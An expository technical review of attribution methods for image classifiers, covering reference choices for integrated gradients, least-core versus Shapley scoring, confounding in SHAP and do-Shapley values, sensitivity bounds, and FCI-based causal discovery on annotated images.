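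Integrating along a straight path always gives zero attribution to a feature that has the same value in the image and the reference. Integrated gradients with a black reference can therefore miss dark objects, because their black pixels already match the reference. Kavak and Wachinger give the example of a dark ski mask, which gets almost no attribution however much the classifier relies on it. The background scores 0 in the empty-water example for the same reason.

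Several recent methods use image generators to create curved paths, on the theory that more realistic intermediate images will give better attributions. These methods usually also replace the black reference with noise. To find out which change helped, Kavak and Wachinger kept the endpoints and straightened the paths. With one generator, straight paths did better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With another, they did better in 10 and worse in 13. Curved paths thus had no consistent advantage. A single image of random noise, made without a generator, usually did as well as or better than the generated references.

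### Black, blurred, averaged, inpainted or sampled

A reference should remove the information in a feature without adding any, but no reference is neutral for every classifier. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) lists many options, including black, a random colour, noise, the average colour of the dataset or the image, and the image's own pixels, shuffled.

Black is a common default reference colour, but a classifier may treat it as evidence. On a chest X-ray, air looks dark, so a black patch could suggest air around the lung. The average colour avoids extreme values but still produces flat patches that few photographs contain. Blurring keeps the main colours and layout, so a blurred lake may still look like a lake. The background's score then reflects only the detail that blurring removed.

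Inpainting fills a hole with a plausible continuation of the surroundings. Removing the bird this way comes closest to showing the classifier the water alone. But Bersch and colleagues found that automatic inpainting often left repeated textures, impossible structures or pieces of the object, so they supervised it by hand and inspected every scene. If part of a wing remains, the classifier may still recognise a bird, which would make the bird's attribution score too low.

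An analyst who samples references from real photographs compares the image with the rest of a collection. As with the lake scenes, the attribution depends on which collection the analyst uses. Combining regions from different photographs also produces unrealistic inputs.

In some experiments, the choice of reference image matters a great deal. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested ordinary integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with three references. Its accuracy score combines two tests. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks how quickly the class score falls, and the insertion test adds them first and tracks how quickly it rises. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black reference, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own version of the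 method varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345.

Kavak and Wachinger also found black to be a poor choice. They used straight paths with several references and averaged the results over three datasets and two networks. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion:

| Reference | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Photographs from the dataset | 0.174 | 0.372 |
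| One image of random noise | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| 16 images of random noise, averaged | 0.090 | 0.458 |

These tests replace the pixels they remove, and Kavak and Wachinger used the dataset's average colour as the replacement. Noise that varies around the middle of the colour range may do well partly because it resembles that colour. An attribution can also do well in these tests without answering the reader's question. An engineer who asks whether a classifier would recognise birds on land needs land as the reference, however well noise does in the tests.

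Other evidence suggests that the choice of background sometimes matters little. When Bersch and colleagues put objects on plain black, white or noise, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, with little difference between the three. But these results are averages over many images, and the choice can still matter for a single image. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a network recognised an insect in front of a randomly chosen scene but not in front of black.

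The effect of changing the reference also depends on the network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve references for its method and found that none was consistently best. On one network, replacing the average colour with a blurred reference reduced the overlap between the attribution and the object from 0.123 to 0.097. On another, the overlap barely changed, from 0.156 to 0.154. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons in which black gave unreliable results and average images did better, but also one in which no candidate was best. Analysts probably do better to choose the reference that matches their question, then repeat the calculation with a reasonable alternative to check whether the conclusion holds.

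### Features that help only in a nearly empty picture

Even with a fixed reference, a Shapley value averages a feature's effect on the output over many contexts, the different sets of other features that may be present. Many contexts show only fragments of the photograph. A feature can raise the output in those contexts but lower it in the complete image, and the average may then hide the decrease.

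Suppose a classifier looks for cats, and a photograph shows a cat's ears, its tail and a red marker. With absent features hidden, the classifier gives these scores for "cat":

| Visible features | Without marker | With marker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ears nor tail | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ears only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Tail only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ears and tail | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The marker adds 0.2 to the output unless both parts of the cat are already visible, in which case it subtracts 0.2. It is equally likely to join first, second or last, so its Shapley value is (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.07. Removing the marker from the photograph would raise the output from 0.7 to 0.9, even though its positive score suggests that it helps the classifier detect a cat.

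Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, call such a feature a contextual distractor. Their definition requires only that the feature lowers the target score when it joins the rest of the complete image. They propose comparing Shapley values with the least core, another way of dividing a total in game theory. The scores must still add up to v(N), the output for the complete image in this example. In addition, the scores of every subset S should add up to at least v(S), the output that the subset produces by itself. It is often impossible to satisfy all these demands, so the method allows every subset to fall short by up to ε and makes ε as small as possible:

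$$\min_{x,\;\varepsilon\ge 0}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N),\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } S\subseteq N$$

In the example, the ears and tail produce 0.9 by themselves, but the total available is only 0.7. They could score 0.9 together only if the marker scored −0.2. But the marker produces 0.2 by itself, so it should score at least 0.2. The smallest shortfall that reconciles these two requirements is ε = 0.2, which gives the marker a score of 0. The ears and tail share the remaining 0.7, and each can score anything from 0.3 to 0.4. The least core can thus contain many sets of scores, and the analyst needs a further rule to choose one.

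The complete image limits how much credit a distractor D can receive. Let C be all the other features. Their scores must add up to at least v(C) − ε, so the score left for the distractor satisfies

$$x_D\le v(N)-v(C)+\varepsilon$$

The difference v(N) − v(C) is the distractor's effect in the complete image. In the example, adding the marker to the complete cat changes the output by −0.2. A distractor's Shapley value can exceed this difference, because helpful effects in small contexts can outweigh a harmful effect in the complete image. The least core reduces the distractor's credit, but its score is not an effect size either, since it gives the marker 0 rather than −0.2.

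Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to recognise dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog picture, 30% of the cat pictures and no bird pictures. They then divided cat pictures into 64 patches and selected the pictures in which the marker helped when little of the cat was visible and hurt when most of it was. For a ResNet-50, the average score of a marker patch was 0.22 with Shapley values and 0.04 with the least core. For a vision transformer, the scores were 0.42 and −0.22, so the two methods' scores differed even in sign.

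The same thing can happen without an artificial marker. In one photograph of a stove, the visible parts of a partly hidden image already showed strong evidence of a stove, and adding the fire lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was still 3.60, while its least core score was 0.85. Across 354 regions that switched from helping to hurting a ResNet-50, the average Shapley value was 2.34 and the average least core score was 1.26. Randomly placed regions without this reversal scored slightly higher under the least core than under Shapley values, so the least core doesn't lower every region's score.

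The researchers selected these photographs because they showed the reversal, so the averages do not measure how common it is. The choice of reference may also contribute to the reversal. In the tests on natural photographs, the researchers filled hidden patches with ImageNet's average colour, so the contexts in which a fire helped were often mostly flat colour. A different filling could change how much the fire helped in those contexts, which would change both attributions.

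Computing the least core exactly is impractical for most images, since 64 patches have 2⁶⁴ subsets and each subset adds a constraint. In the marker experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues sampled about 6,400 subsets. An analyst who already suspects the marker can run the classifier with and without it, keeping the rest of the photograph visible, but still needs something to put in its place.

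## How does hidden confounding undermine an interventional attribution?

Hidden confounding can arise when the analyst replaces an image's pixels with a short list of features. A hidden confounder needs a route to the classifier's output that the analyst hasn't recorded. No such route exists when the analyst works with the pixels themselves, because the output is a fixed function of the pixels and the image file contains every number the classifier receives.

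Janzing and colleagues illustrate a case where hidden confounding does no harm, using three inputs that share a hidden common cause and together determine the output. An analyst can find the expected output when the first input is set to a given value by averaging over the other two, as marginal SHAP does, without knowing the common cause. In duck photographs, for example, the location affects both the water pixels and the duck pixels, but it can affect the output only through pixels, so an analyst who has all the pixels doesn't need to know the location.

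A feature list omits some causal routes to the output. Sani and colleagues call the result induced unmeasured confounding, because the analyst's choice of features creates it. For example, a program might draw a circle first, and the circle might affect both whether the program adds a rectangle and what the classifier outputs. If the list includes only the rectangle, the circle is a hidden confounder.

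An omitted feature can distort the attribution without causing the listed feature. In Sani and colleagues' graph, the true label causes the features, so two features can be associated because the same disease causes both. Suppose pneumonia causes both cloudy patches in the lung and an effusion, and a classifier responds only to the patches. It will still tend to give higher scores to X-rays with effusions. If the analyst lists both findings, a good surrogate can attribute the higher scores to the patches, but if the patches are missing from the list, it will attribute them to the effusion.

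### The arithmetic of an omitted circle

Suppose the program draws the circle first and the annotators record only the rectangle. As before, the surrogate predicts 0.74 for images with a rectangle and 0.26 for the rest, so marginal SHAP gives a present rectangle a score of 0.24. The 0.74 is high because 80% of the images with a rectangle also have a circle. Forcing the program to draw a rectangle would leave the chance of a circle at 50%, so the expected output would be

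$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(R=1)]=0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.50$$

This is the same as the overall average, so the rectangle has no effect and the whole score of 0.24 comes from confounding. A circle raises the output by 0.8, and seeing a rectangle raises the probability of a circle by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, so the score is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If either 0.8 or 0.3 were zero instead, omitting the circle would not bias the rectangle's score.

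Confounding can also conceal a real effect. Sani and colleagues show that a feature's score can be zero even though the feature affects the output. This happens with the same collection of shapes if the classifier gives these scores:

| | Rectangle | No rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| No circle | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Adding a rectangle always lowers the classifier's output by 0.3, while adding a circle raises it by 0.5. A circle appears in 80% of images with a rectangle but only 20% of images without one. The average output is therefore the same for images with a rectangle (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50) and images without one (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50). An attribution that omits the circle compares only these averages, so it gives the rectangle a score of 0.

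Recording more features may not help, and can even create new errors. In the simulation by Sani and colleagues, horizontal bars also made rectangles more likely, which makes the rectangle a collider. Returning to the original classifier, suppose half of the images have a bar, independently of the circle, and the chance of a rectangle is 90% with a circle and a bar, 70% with only a circle, 30% with only a bar and 10% with neither. A surrogate fitted to the bar and the rectangle then predicts:

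| | Rectangle | No rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Bar | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| No bar | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The bar lowers every prediction by 0.10 because it offers another explanation for the rectangle, which makes a circle less likely. For an image with a bar and a rectangle, marginal SHAP gives the bar −0.05 and the rectangle 0.25, although neither affects the classifier.

### Interventions on the surrogate

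Marginal SHAP is also called interventional SHAP, but it is still subject to these problems. Sarpong and Commey use "interventional" for the marginal value function, and Heskes and colleagues describe how the argument of Janzing and colleagues was adopted in TreeSHAP's interventional version. That argument concerns interventions on a program's inputs, and when the features are annotations, the program is the surrogate.

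Setting the rectangle's entry in the table to 1 makes the surrogate predict 0.74, but it doesn't change any image or run the image classifier. More data will not correct the error, because 0.74 is exactly the classifier's average output for images with a rectangle.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study a simpler measure, the change in a model's prediction when one feature goes from absent to present and the others stay the same. They call it "inherently association" because the model has only learned which things occur together. A model of drownings may predict more of them when ice cream sales go up. They prove that, under four conditions, the average change is nonzero for the outcome's direct causes and for no other feature. The model must have learned the probabilities precisely, every causal link must produce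 a statistical dependence in the data, no feature can be an effect of the outcome, and every relevant variable must be recorded.

They then consider unrecorded direct causes and distinguish three cases, which match the three drawing programs. If the program draws the rectangle first, the rectangle is what they call an activator of the unrecorded circle. If it draws the circle first, the rectangle is a proxy for the circle. If a template fixes both shapes, the circle has no recorded cause or effect, and they consider a causal interpretation impossible.

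Cheng and colleagues accept activators and proxies as substitutes for the unrecorded cause. A proxy may well help an engineer guess that something near the rectangles matters, but removing the rectangles would not change the output. The engineer can't tell which case applies because all three programs produce the same collection of images.

They also propose screening out some false findings by discarding any feature that is unrelated to the outcome when considered alone. This would remove the bar, because images with and without a bar both average 0.50, but it would not remove the rectangle.

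The SHAP project's documentation includes a similar warning. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, write that SHAP finds the most informative relationships between features and a predicted outcome, and caution against assuming that it also finds what decision makers should change. Researchers also have to be careful with the terminology. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which tested the software's interventional mode, notes that this mode relies on background data and does not exactly implement causal SHAP.

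### do-Shapley values and identifiability

A do-Shapley value is based on interventions on the features themselves. Here v(S) is the expected output after someone sets the features in S, and the analyst's causal graph determines what else changes. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* proposed these values in 2022 as the only measure of causal contribution with a certain set of desirable properties. The method of Heskes and colleagues needs only a rough causal order, but the 2022 method needs the full graph, including a double-headed arrow between any two variables that may share a hidden cause.

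If the program draws the circle first, the rectangle's do-Shapley value is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, which is correct. But we can calculate v({rectangle}) from records that omit circles only if the effect is identifiable, meaning that any two causal models with the same graph and the same observed data give the same value for it.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models. In both, a hidden variable U determines X, so that X = U. In the first model Y = X − U + noise, and in the second Y is only the noise. X and U always cancel in the observed data, so the two models produce identical records. But setting X to 1 changes the average of Y to 1 in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second. Both models fit a graph in which X may affect Y, and X and Y may share a hidden cause.

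Do-Shapley values can sometimes be calculated despite a hidden common cause, so Sani and colleagues are a little too strict in listing them among the methods that assume no hidden confounding. Suppose a hidden template determines both the rectangle and the circle in an image, and the analyst records both shapes. The analyst can still calculate v({rectangle}) by averaging the output over circles, just as Janzing and colleagues averaged over the inputs that nobody had set. The calculation would fail if the rectangle might also cause the circle, because the analyst could not use the records to separate that effect from the template's influence.

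### One causal model for every intervention

Even when every effect is identifiable, do-Shapley values used to be impractical to compute. With ten features there are 1,024 subsets, and each may need its own formula. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. Age affects education, so the expected salary after setting education to e is

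$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(e)]=\mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid e,A]\bigr]$$

where A is age. The older approach derives such a formula for every subset and fits separate models to the terms.

Parafita and colleagues instead train a single causal model with the structure of the given graph to reproduce the joint distribution of all the recorded variables. To find the effect of an intervention, they replace the equation for the chosen feature with a fixed value, generate samples from the altered model and average the outcomes.

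The trained model's equations may differ from the real ones. This doesn't change the result for an identifiable effect, because all models with the same graph and the same observed distribution imply the same value for it. If the effect isn't identifiable, the trained model will still produce a number, but another model that fits the data equally well could produce a different one. Parafita and colleagues therefore check each intervention for identifiability and stop if any check fails.

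A method for estimating do-Shapley values was tested 30 times on simulated data for which the true values could be calculated. Models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, while marginal SHAP gave substantially different scores. The conclusions were the same when a common cause was hidden in a way that left the effects identifiable. In another test, the method explained a sample with 100 features in about 21 minutes. However, it requires a known causal graph and is reportedly sensitive to mistakes in it.

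They also prove that when the features do not fully determine the outcome, the unexplained part is the do-Shapley value of the random noise, provided that the noise is additive and no hidden confounder affects the outcome. Suppose an analyst lists only the rectangle for an image with both shapes and wrongly makes these assumptions. The rectangle gets 0.24 and the noise gets 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16, although the whole 0.40 comes from the circle.

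In 2026, Witter and colleagues made identifiability easier to check. They proved that if an intervention on several features is not identifiable, then some intervention on a single feature isn't either. They conclude that a do-Shapley value is identifiable if and only if v({j}) is identifiable for every feature j. With 20 features, an analyst needs 20 checks instead of more than a million.

The "only if" part of their proof covers only the score of the feature that fails the check, but other scores can become unidentifiable too. Suppose the list contains the rectangle and bright light, and half of the images are bright, at random. In the records, bright light raises the output by 0.2 in images with a rectangle and has no effect in the others. Rectangles could be making the classifier sensitive to light, or hidden circles that appear exactly when rectangles do could be responsible. Part of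 the light's Shapley value is its contribution after someone has put a rectangle in every image. All the images would then be sensitive to light if rectangles are responsible, but only half would be if circles are. For a bright image with a rectangle, the light's score is 0.075 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, even though nothing confounds the light itself.

If the rectangle is the only feature on the list, its do-Shapley value depends on which arrows the analyst allows in the graph:

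| Assumed graph | v({rectangle}) | Rectangle's do-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle may affect the output, no hidden common cause | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Hidden common cause, rectangle has no effect | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rectangle may affect the output, hidden common cause allowed | Not identifiable | Not identifiable |

The records are the same in every row. The last row describes an analyst who knows only that annotators may have missed something. By the theorem of Witter and colleagues, this analyst cannot compute any do-Shapley value from observed data for a list that includes this rectangle. Some patterns among several recorded features can help narrow down the graph, but a table with only the rectangle and the output has none.

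### What the records still rule out

The data still limit how large the effect can be. Finding these limits is called partial identification, which *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) describes as deriving bounds on a causal quantity when the assumptions don't determine its exact value. According to *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), Manski derived bounds in 1990 that use only the extreme values an outcome can take.

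Let Y₁ be the score an image would get with a rectangle and Y₀ the score it would get without one. The average of Y₁ splits into images that have a rectangle and images that don't:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1]=P(R=1)\,\mathbb{E}[Y_1\mid R=1]+P(R=0)\,\mathbb{E}[Y_1\mid R=0]$$

Half of the images already have a rectangle, and their average score is 0.74. Nobody has seen the other half with a rectangle, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The average of Y₁ is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.37 and at most 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.87. In the same way, the average of Y₀ is at least 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13 and at most 0.13 + 0.5 = 0.63. The rectangle's effect is the difference between the two averages, so

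$$0.37-0.63=-0.26\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[Y_1]-\mathbb{E}[Y_0]\;\le\;0.87-0.13=0.74$$

The effect would be −0.26 if adding a rectangle to any image without one reduced its score to 0, and removing the rectangle from any image with one raised its score to 1. Such a classifier would be strange, but it fits the records. For an image with a rectangle, the do-Shapley value is the average of Y₁ minus 0.50, so it lies between −0.13 and 0.37. This range includes both marginal SHAP's 0.24 and the correct value of 0.

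For any yes-or-no feature and any output between 0 and 1, the bounds on the effect are exactly 1 apart and always include zero. They can rule out very large effects, but without further assumptions they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Collecting more images makes the observed averages more precise but doesn't bring the bounds closer together.

The bounds also depend on the range of the output. If the analyst knows that this classifier only gives scores from 0.1 to 0.9, the bounds shrink to −0.16 and 0.64. A logit can take any value, and *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) notes that Manski-type bounds are infinite for such outcomes.

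### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

A sensitivity analysis narrows the bounds by assuming that hidden confounding is no stronger than a chosen limit. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a common version, the marginal sensitivity model, which has one parameter, Γ. In the example, the hidden cause can multiply or divide the odds that an image has a rectangle by at most Γ, so Γ = 1 means no confounding. In the original collection, the odds of a rectangle are 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 with a circle and 1 to 4 without one, so the correct value is Γ = 4.

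To find the lower bound for Γ = 4, the analyst has to work out how low the images without a rectangle could score if they had one. Of the images that do have a rectangle, 80% score 0.9 and 20% score 0.1. The model allows each of these shares to be up to four times larger or smaller in the other group. In the worst case, 80% of the other images would score 0.1 and 20% would score 0.9, for an average of 0.26. The average of Y₁ is then 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.50. By the same reasoning, the average of Y₀ could be as high as 0.50, so the smallest possible effect is 0. Other values of Γ give these bounds:

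| Γ | Smallest possible effect | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| No limit | −0.16 | 0.64 |

The last row matches the bounds for scores between 0.1 and 0.9 because the model only changes how common the observed scores are. From this table, an analyst could report that the rectangle raises the output unless a hidden cause changes the odds of a rectangle by a factor of four or more. This is more informative than a single score of 0.24 because a reader can consider whether such a cause is likely.

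The sensitivity parameter Γ has to come from outside the data. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* judges its sensitivity parameters by informally comparing them with the strength of recorded confounders. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) measures the recorded confounders more systematically. It calculates how an estimated effect changes when the analyst adjusts for only some of the recorded variables, then uses the Shapley formula to divide the confounding among them. But it assumes that adjusting for all the recorded variables is enough to remove confounding, so it can provide a comparison for a hidden confounder but can't detect one.

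Such comparisons can easily mislead when people chose which features to record. If the strongest recorded feature doubles the odds of a rectangle, an analyst might settle on Γ = 2 and report an effect between 0.32 and 0.56. The true effect, 0, would fall outside these bounds because the unrecorded circle was stronger than any recorded feature. Audits of medical classifiers have found influential cues that were not on any checklist, so analysts should probably allow for hidden causes stronger than the recorded ones.

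For features with a continuous range, such as a rectangle's size, *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) narrows the bounds by assuming that neither the outcome nor the chance of each feature value changes too abruptly. The analyst then has to choose a maximum rate of change instead of Γ.

*Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* limits the number of hidden groups. Suppose there are only two hidden groups of images, and each group has one fixed score with a rectangle and one fixed score without. Only two explanations then fit the records. Either the groups always score 0.9 and 0.1 and the rectangle has no effect, or adding a rectangle raises one group from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers the other from 0.9 to 0.1. In the second case, the first group makes up 80% of the images, so the average effect is 0.8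 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. The assumption reduces a range of possible effects to two, but the analyst still can't tell from the records whether the rectangle affects the scores.

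## What can annotated images alone show about the causes of a prediction?

An analyst who has recorded several features can sometimes detect a hidden cause from the records, without editing an image or looking inside the classifier. Sani and colleagues proposed doing this with causal discovery, which searches for causal graphs that could have produced the data. They tabulate each image's annotated features and the classifier's output, then run the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm, which allows for hidden common causes. The resulting graph can suggest which features affect the output, but not by how much, and it describes the whole collection rather than a single image.

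### How FCI finds a hidden cause

In an example from the previous section, circles and bars each made rectangles more likely, and the classifier responded only to circles. When circles were missing from the list of annotated features, marginal SHAP gave both bars and rectangles nonzero scores, whereas FCI correctly identifies neither as a cause of the prediction.

The procedure starts by linking every pair of variables. It then tests whether each pair is independent, first across all images and then among images that share the same values of other variables, and deletes the link if it finds independence. Here it deletes the link between the bar and the output, because the output averages 0.50 both for images with a bar and for images without one. The links between the bar and the rectangle and between the rectangle and the output remain.

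FCI then infers the directions of causation. If rectangles raised the output, images with bars would score higher on average, because more of them have rectangles. They don't, so FCI rules out an effect of rectangles on the output. The analyst has also specified that the output cannot affect what an image shows. The rectangle and the output are therefore associated without either causing the other, so something hidden must cause both. FCI cannot identify this hidden cause as a circle. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) makes the general point that a method can detect confounding without identifying the confounder.

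The graph that FCI produces is called a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. Each link has a mark at both ends. An arrowhead or a plain end stands for a causal claim that holds in every causal graph that fits the data, while a circle means that the data leave the question open. Three kinds of link can join a feature to the output:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → output | The feature affects the output |
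| Feature ↔ output | Neither affects the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| Feature ∘→ output | The feature may affect the output, they may share a hidden cause, or both |

A missing link means FCI found no direct effect, but the feature may still affect the output through another feature. For example, if a program draws the rectangle first and the classifier responds to circles, the rectangle affects the output only by making a circle more likely.

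FCI can establish that a feature affects the output only if the records contain the right pattern. Suppose the annotators record all three shapes, and a different classifier responds only to rectangles. Among images with a rectangle, the score does not depend on whether bars or circles are present. If the rectangle and the output shared a hidden cause, the score would depend on bars, for the same reason that bars lowered the surrogate's predictions when the circle was missing. FCI can therefore rule out a hidden cause and draw a plain arrow from the rectangle to the output.

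FCI's result is less certain for the original collection, which contains only circles and rectangles. FCI correctly deletes the link between the rectangle and the output, since rectangles make no difference to the output among images with a circle or among images without one. But it marks the circle as only a possible cause, even though the circle fully determines the output. The same independence would appear in the records if something hidden caused both the circle and the output, and circles made rectangles more likely.

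### What the algorithm assumes

*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) sets out the two main assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, once its direct causes are known. Under faithfulness, variables are never independent merely because several effects cancel out.

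One of the classifiers in the previous section violates faithfulness, because circles exactly cancelled the effect of rectangles on its average score. FCI would delete the link between the rectangle and the output and miss the effect, even with the circle on the list. Exact cancellation should be rare, but Salgado and colleagues warn that effects may nearly cancel in small samples.

Sani and colleagues also assume that the true label causes the features, which cause the pixels, which cause the output. They need features that don't determine one another, unlike "circle" and "round shape" in the earlier example.

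FCI also depends on many statistical tests. It deletes a link when a test fails to detect dependence, and a test on a small sample can easily miss a real effect. Annotation errors can instead make FCI keep a link that it should delete. In the earlier example with mislabelled circles, rectangles still helped to predict the output among images labelled with a circle, so FCI would keep the link between the rectangle and the output and mark the rectangle as a possible cause. Such errors are a concern for the bird photographs that Sani and colleagues used, because a single person annotated each image, according to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026).

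### A simulation with a missing shape

The first version of the simulation, from 2020, used 5,000 images of bars, circles and rectangles. The network reached 81% accuracy, which was close to the maximum because the labels were partly random. The network's output depended on circles and vertical bars, but Sani and colleagues deliberately left circles off the feature list. FCI correctly marked the rectangle as sharing a hidden cause with the output, and the vertical bar as a possible cause.

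The horizontal bar made this possible because it was associated with rectangles but unrelated to the output among images with the same vertical bar. If rectangles had affected the output, the horizontal bar would have been related to the output among those images.

In the version they published in 2025, Sani and colleagues replaced the rectangles with triangles and controlled more tightly what the classifier used. They trained a network on 2,500 images to recognise the four shapes, then trained a logistic regression on 20,000 images to predict the label from the network's outputs. The regression's weights confirmed that only the vertical and horizontal bars mattered. The system reached 77.9% accuracy, where the maximum possible under the equations that generated the labels is about 78%.

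This time they left out the horizontal bar, which also made triangles more likely. FCI again correctly marked the triangle as confounded and the vertical bar as a possible cause. It could rule out the triangle because circles made triangles more likely but had no connection with the output. If the annotators had left out circles as well, FCI could only have marked the triangle as a possible cause. The simulations show that the method can work with thousands of accurately labelled images and a suitable extra feature, which an analyst of real photographs may not have.

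### Birds and chest X-rays

For the bird study, Sani and colleagues balanced their nine classes to get 3,538 photographs. They drew 50 random resamples of these photographs and ran FCI on each, using the 26 merged attributes and the network's predicted class. They counted how often FCI marked each attribute as a cause or a possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape had the highest counts.

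The X-ray study used 240 images, half annotated as showing pneumonia and half with "no findings" in the radiologist's report. The network classified 74.5% of 55 test images correctly. Of the seven findings, effusion, infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) were most often identified as causes or possible causes across 100 resamples.

These lists are easier to interpret than the heatmaps from LIME and SHAP, which highlighted the bird's body or large parts of the lung. But the comparison was uneven, because LIME and SHAP received pixels and explained individual images, while FCI received named features and described a whole collection. It would have been fairer to run SHAP on a surrogate fitted to the same table of annotations and compare the resulting ranking with FCI's.

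The results also look reasonable, since bird experts use wing shape and doctors associate effusion with pneumonia. However, nobody knows which features these two networks used, so Sani and colleagues could not check their findings against a known answer, as they acknowledge. The audits of skin classifiers showed that a network can reach good accuracy using cues no expert would name.

The frequency counts are weaker evidence than they seem because they combine plain arrows with links marked ∘→, so a feature could appear in every resample without FCI ever having ruled out a hidden cause. The three leading X-ray findings sometimes had one kind of link and sometimes the other. Resampling also shows only how much the result depends on which images happened to be in the collection. If the collection is biased, the resamples will be too.

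The choice of X-ray controls probably introduced such a bias. The seven features came from the radiologists' reports, so the control images, chosen for having "no findings", should have had none of them. Suppose a classifier ignores effusion, but gives 0.9 to every X-ray with pneumonia and 0.1 to every control. If 40% of the pneumonia patients have an effusion, X-rays with an effusion average 0.9 and the rest average 0.40. This gap of 0.50 arises because no control has an effusion, and it would be zero if effusion were as common among the controls as among the pneumonia patients.

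FCI allows for hidden causes, so it does not necessarily treat this gap as an effect. But it might well mark effusion as a possible cause, which would count as evidence that effusion affects the prediction. PAGs can also represent associations caused by how a collection was selected, but Sani and colleagues set that possibility aside.

FCI also appears to have been run on all the images, including the training images. A network often labels training images correctly because it has memorized them. For such images, the graph may reflect how the features relate to the label more than how the network uses them.

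### When the graph leaves a question open

If FCI marks most features as possible causes, the analysis supports few firm conclusions. Sani and colleagues say that the recorded features and background assumptions are then not rich enough to identify the causes of the output. The analyst can still use any ↔ links, which rule out features as causes and show that the recorded features leave something out. An engineer might then look at what tends to appear alongside the features with these links.

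Results on other kinds of data suggest that annotated images alone may show little about the causes of a prediction. *Causal Humility* (2026) ran FCI and two other causal discovery algorithms on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of records about people and their salaries. The three graphs differed substantially. In FCI's graph, marital status had a fully directed path to salary, but race, sex and age did not. The other two algorithms produced more definite graphs, but an analyst who ran only one of them would have had no reason to trust its graph over the others.

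The statistical tests also affect the graph. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) recommends reporting which test the analyst used, its significance threshold, the largest number of variables held fixed at once, and the sets of variables that led to important deletions. Sani and colleagues report the first three. They used a chi-squared test with a threshold of 5% for the birds and 1% for the X-rays, and in the bird study they held at most four attributes fixed at once to keep the computation manageable.

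Background knowledge can rule out some causal graphs. For example, a doctor might know that one finding cannot cause another. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) used a language model as the expert to decide the direction of causation between concepts in photographs of faces. This produces a more definite graph, but any mistake by the expert becomes part of the explanation.

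In 2026, Salgado and colleagues applied FCI to data on diabetes and on *Titanic* passengers, and they too treat the resulting graphs cautiously, as candidate hypotheses. The *Titanic* graph ends in whether a passenger survived, so it concerns the causes of survival, which can differ from what a particular model uses to predict it.

### Testing one feature at a time

A simpler method asks whether a feature and the output are still related among images with the same true label. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, start from Reichenbach's common cause principle, which says that two dependent variables must be linked by causation. Either one causes the other or something else causes both. The output cannot cause the feature. In their causal graph, the only possible common cause is the true label. If the feature X and the output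 Ŷ remain dependent once the label Y is fixed, written

$$X\not\perp\!\!\!\perp \hat Y\mid Y$$

they conclude that the classifier uses the feature.

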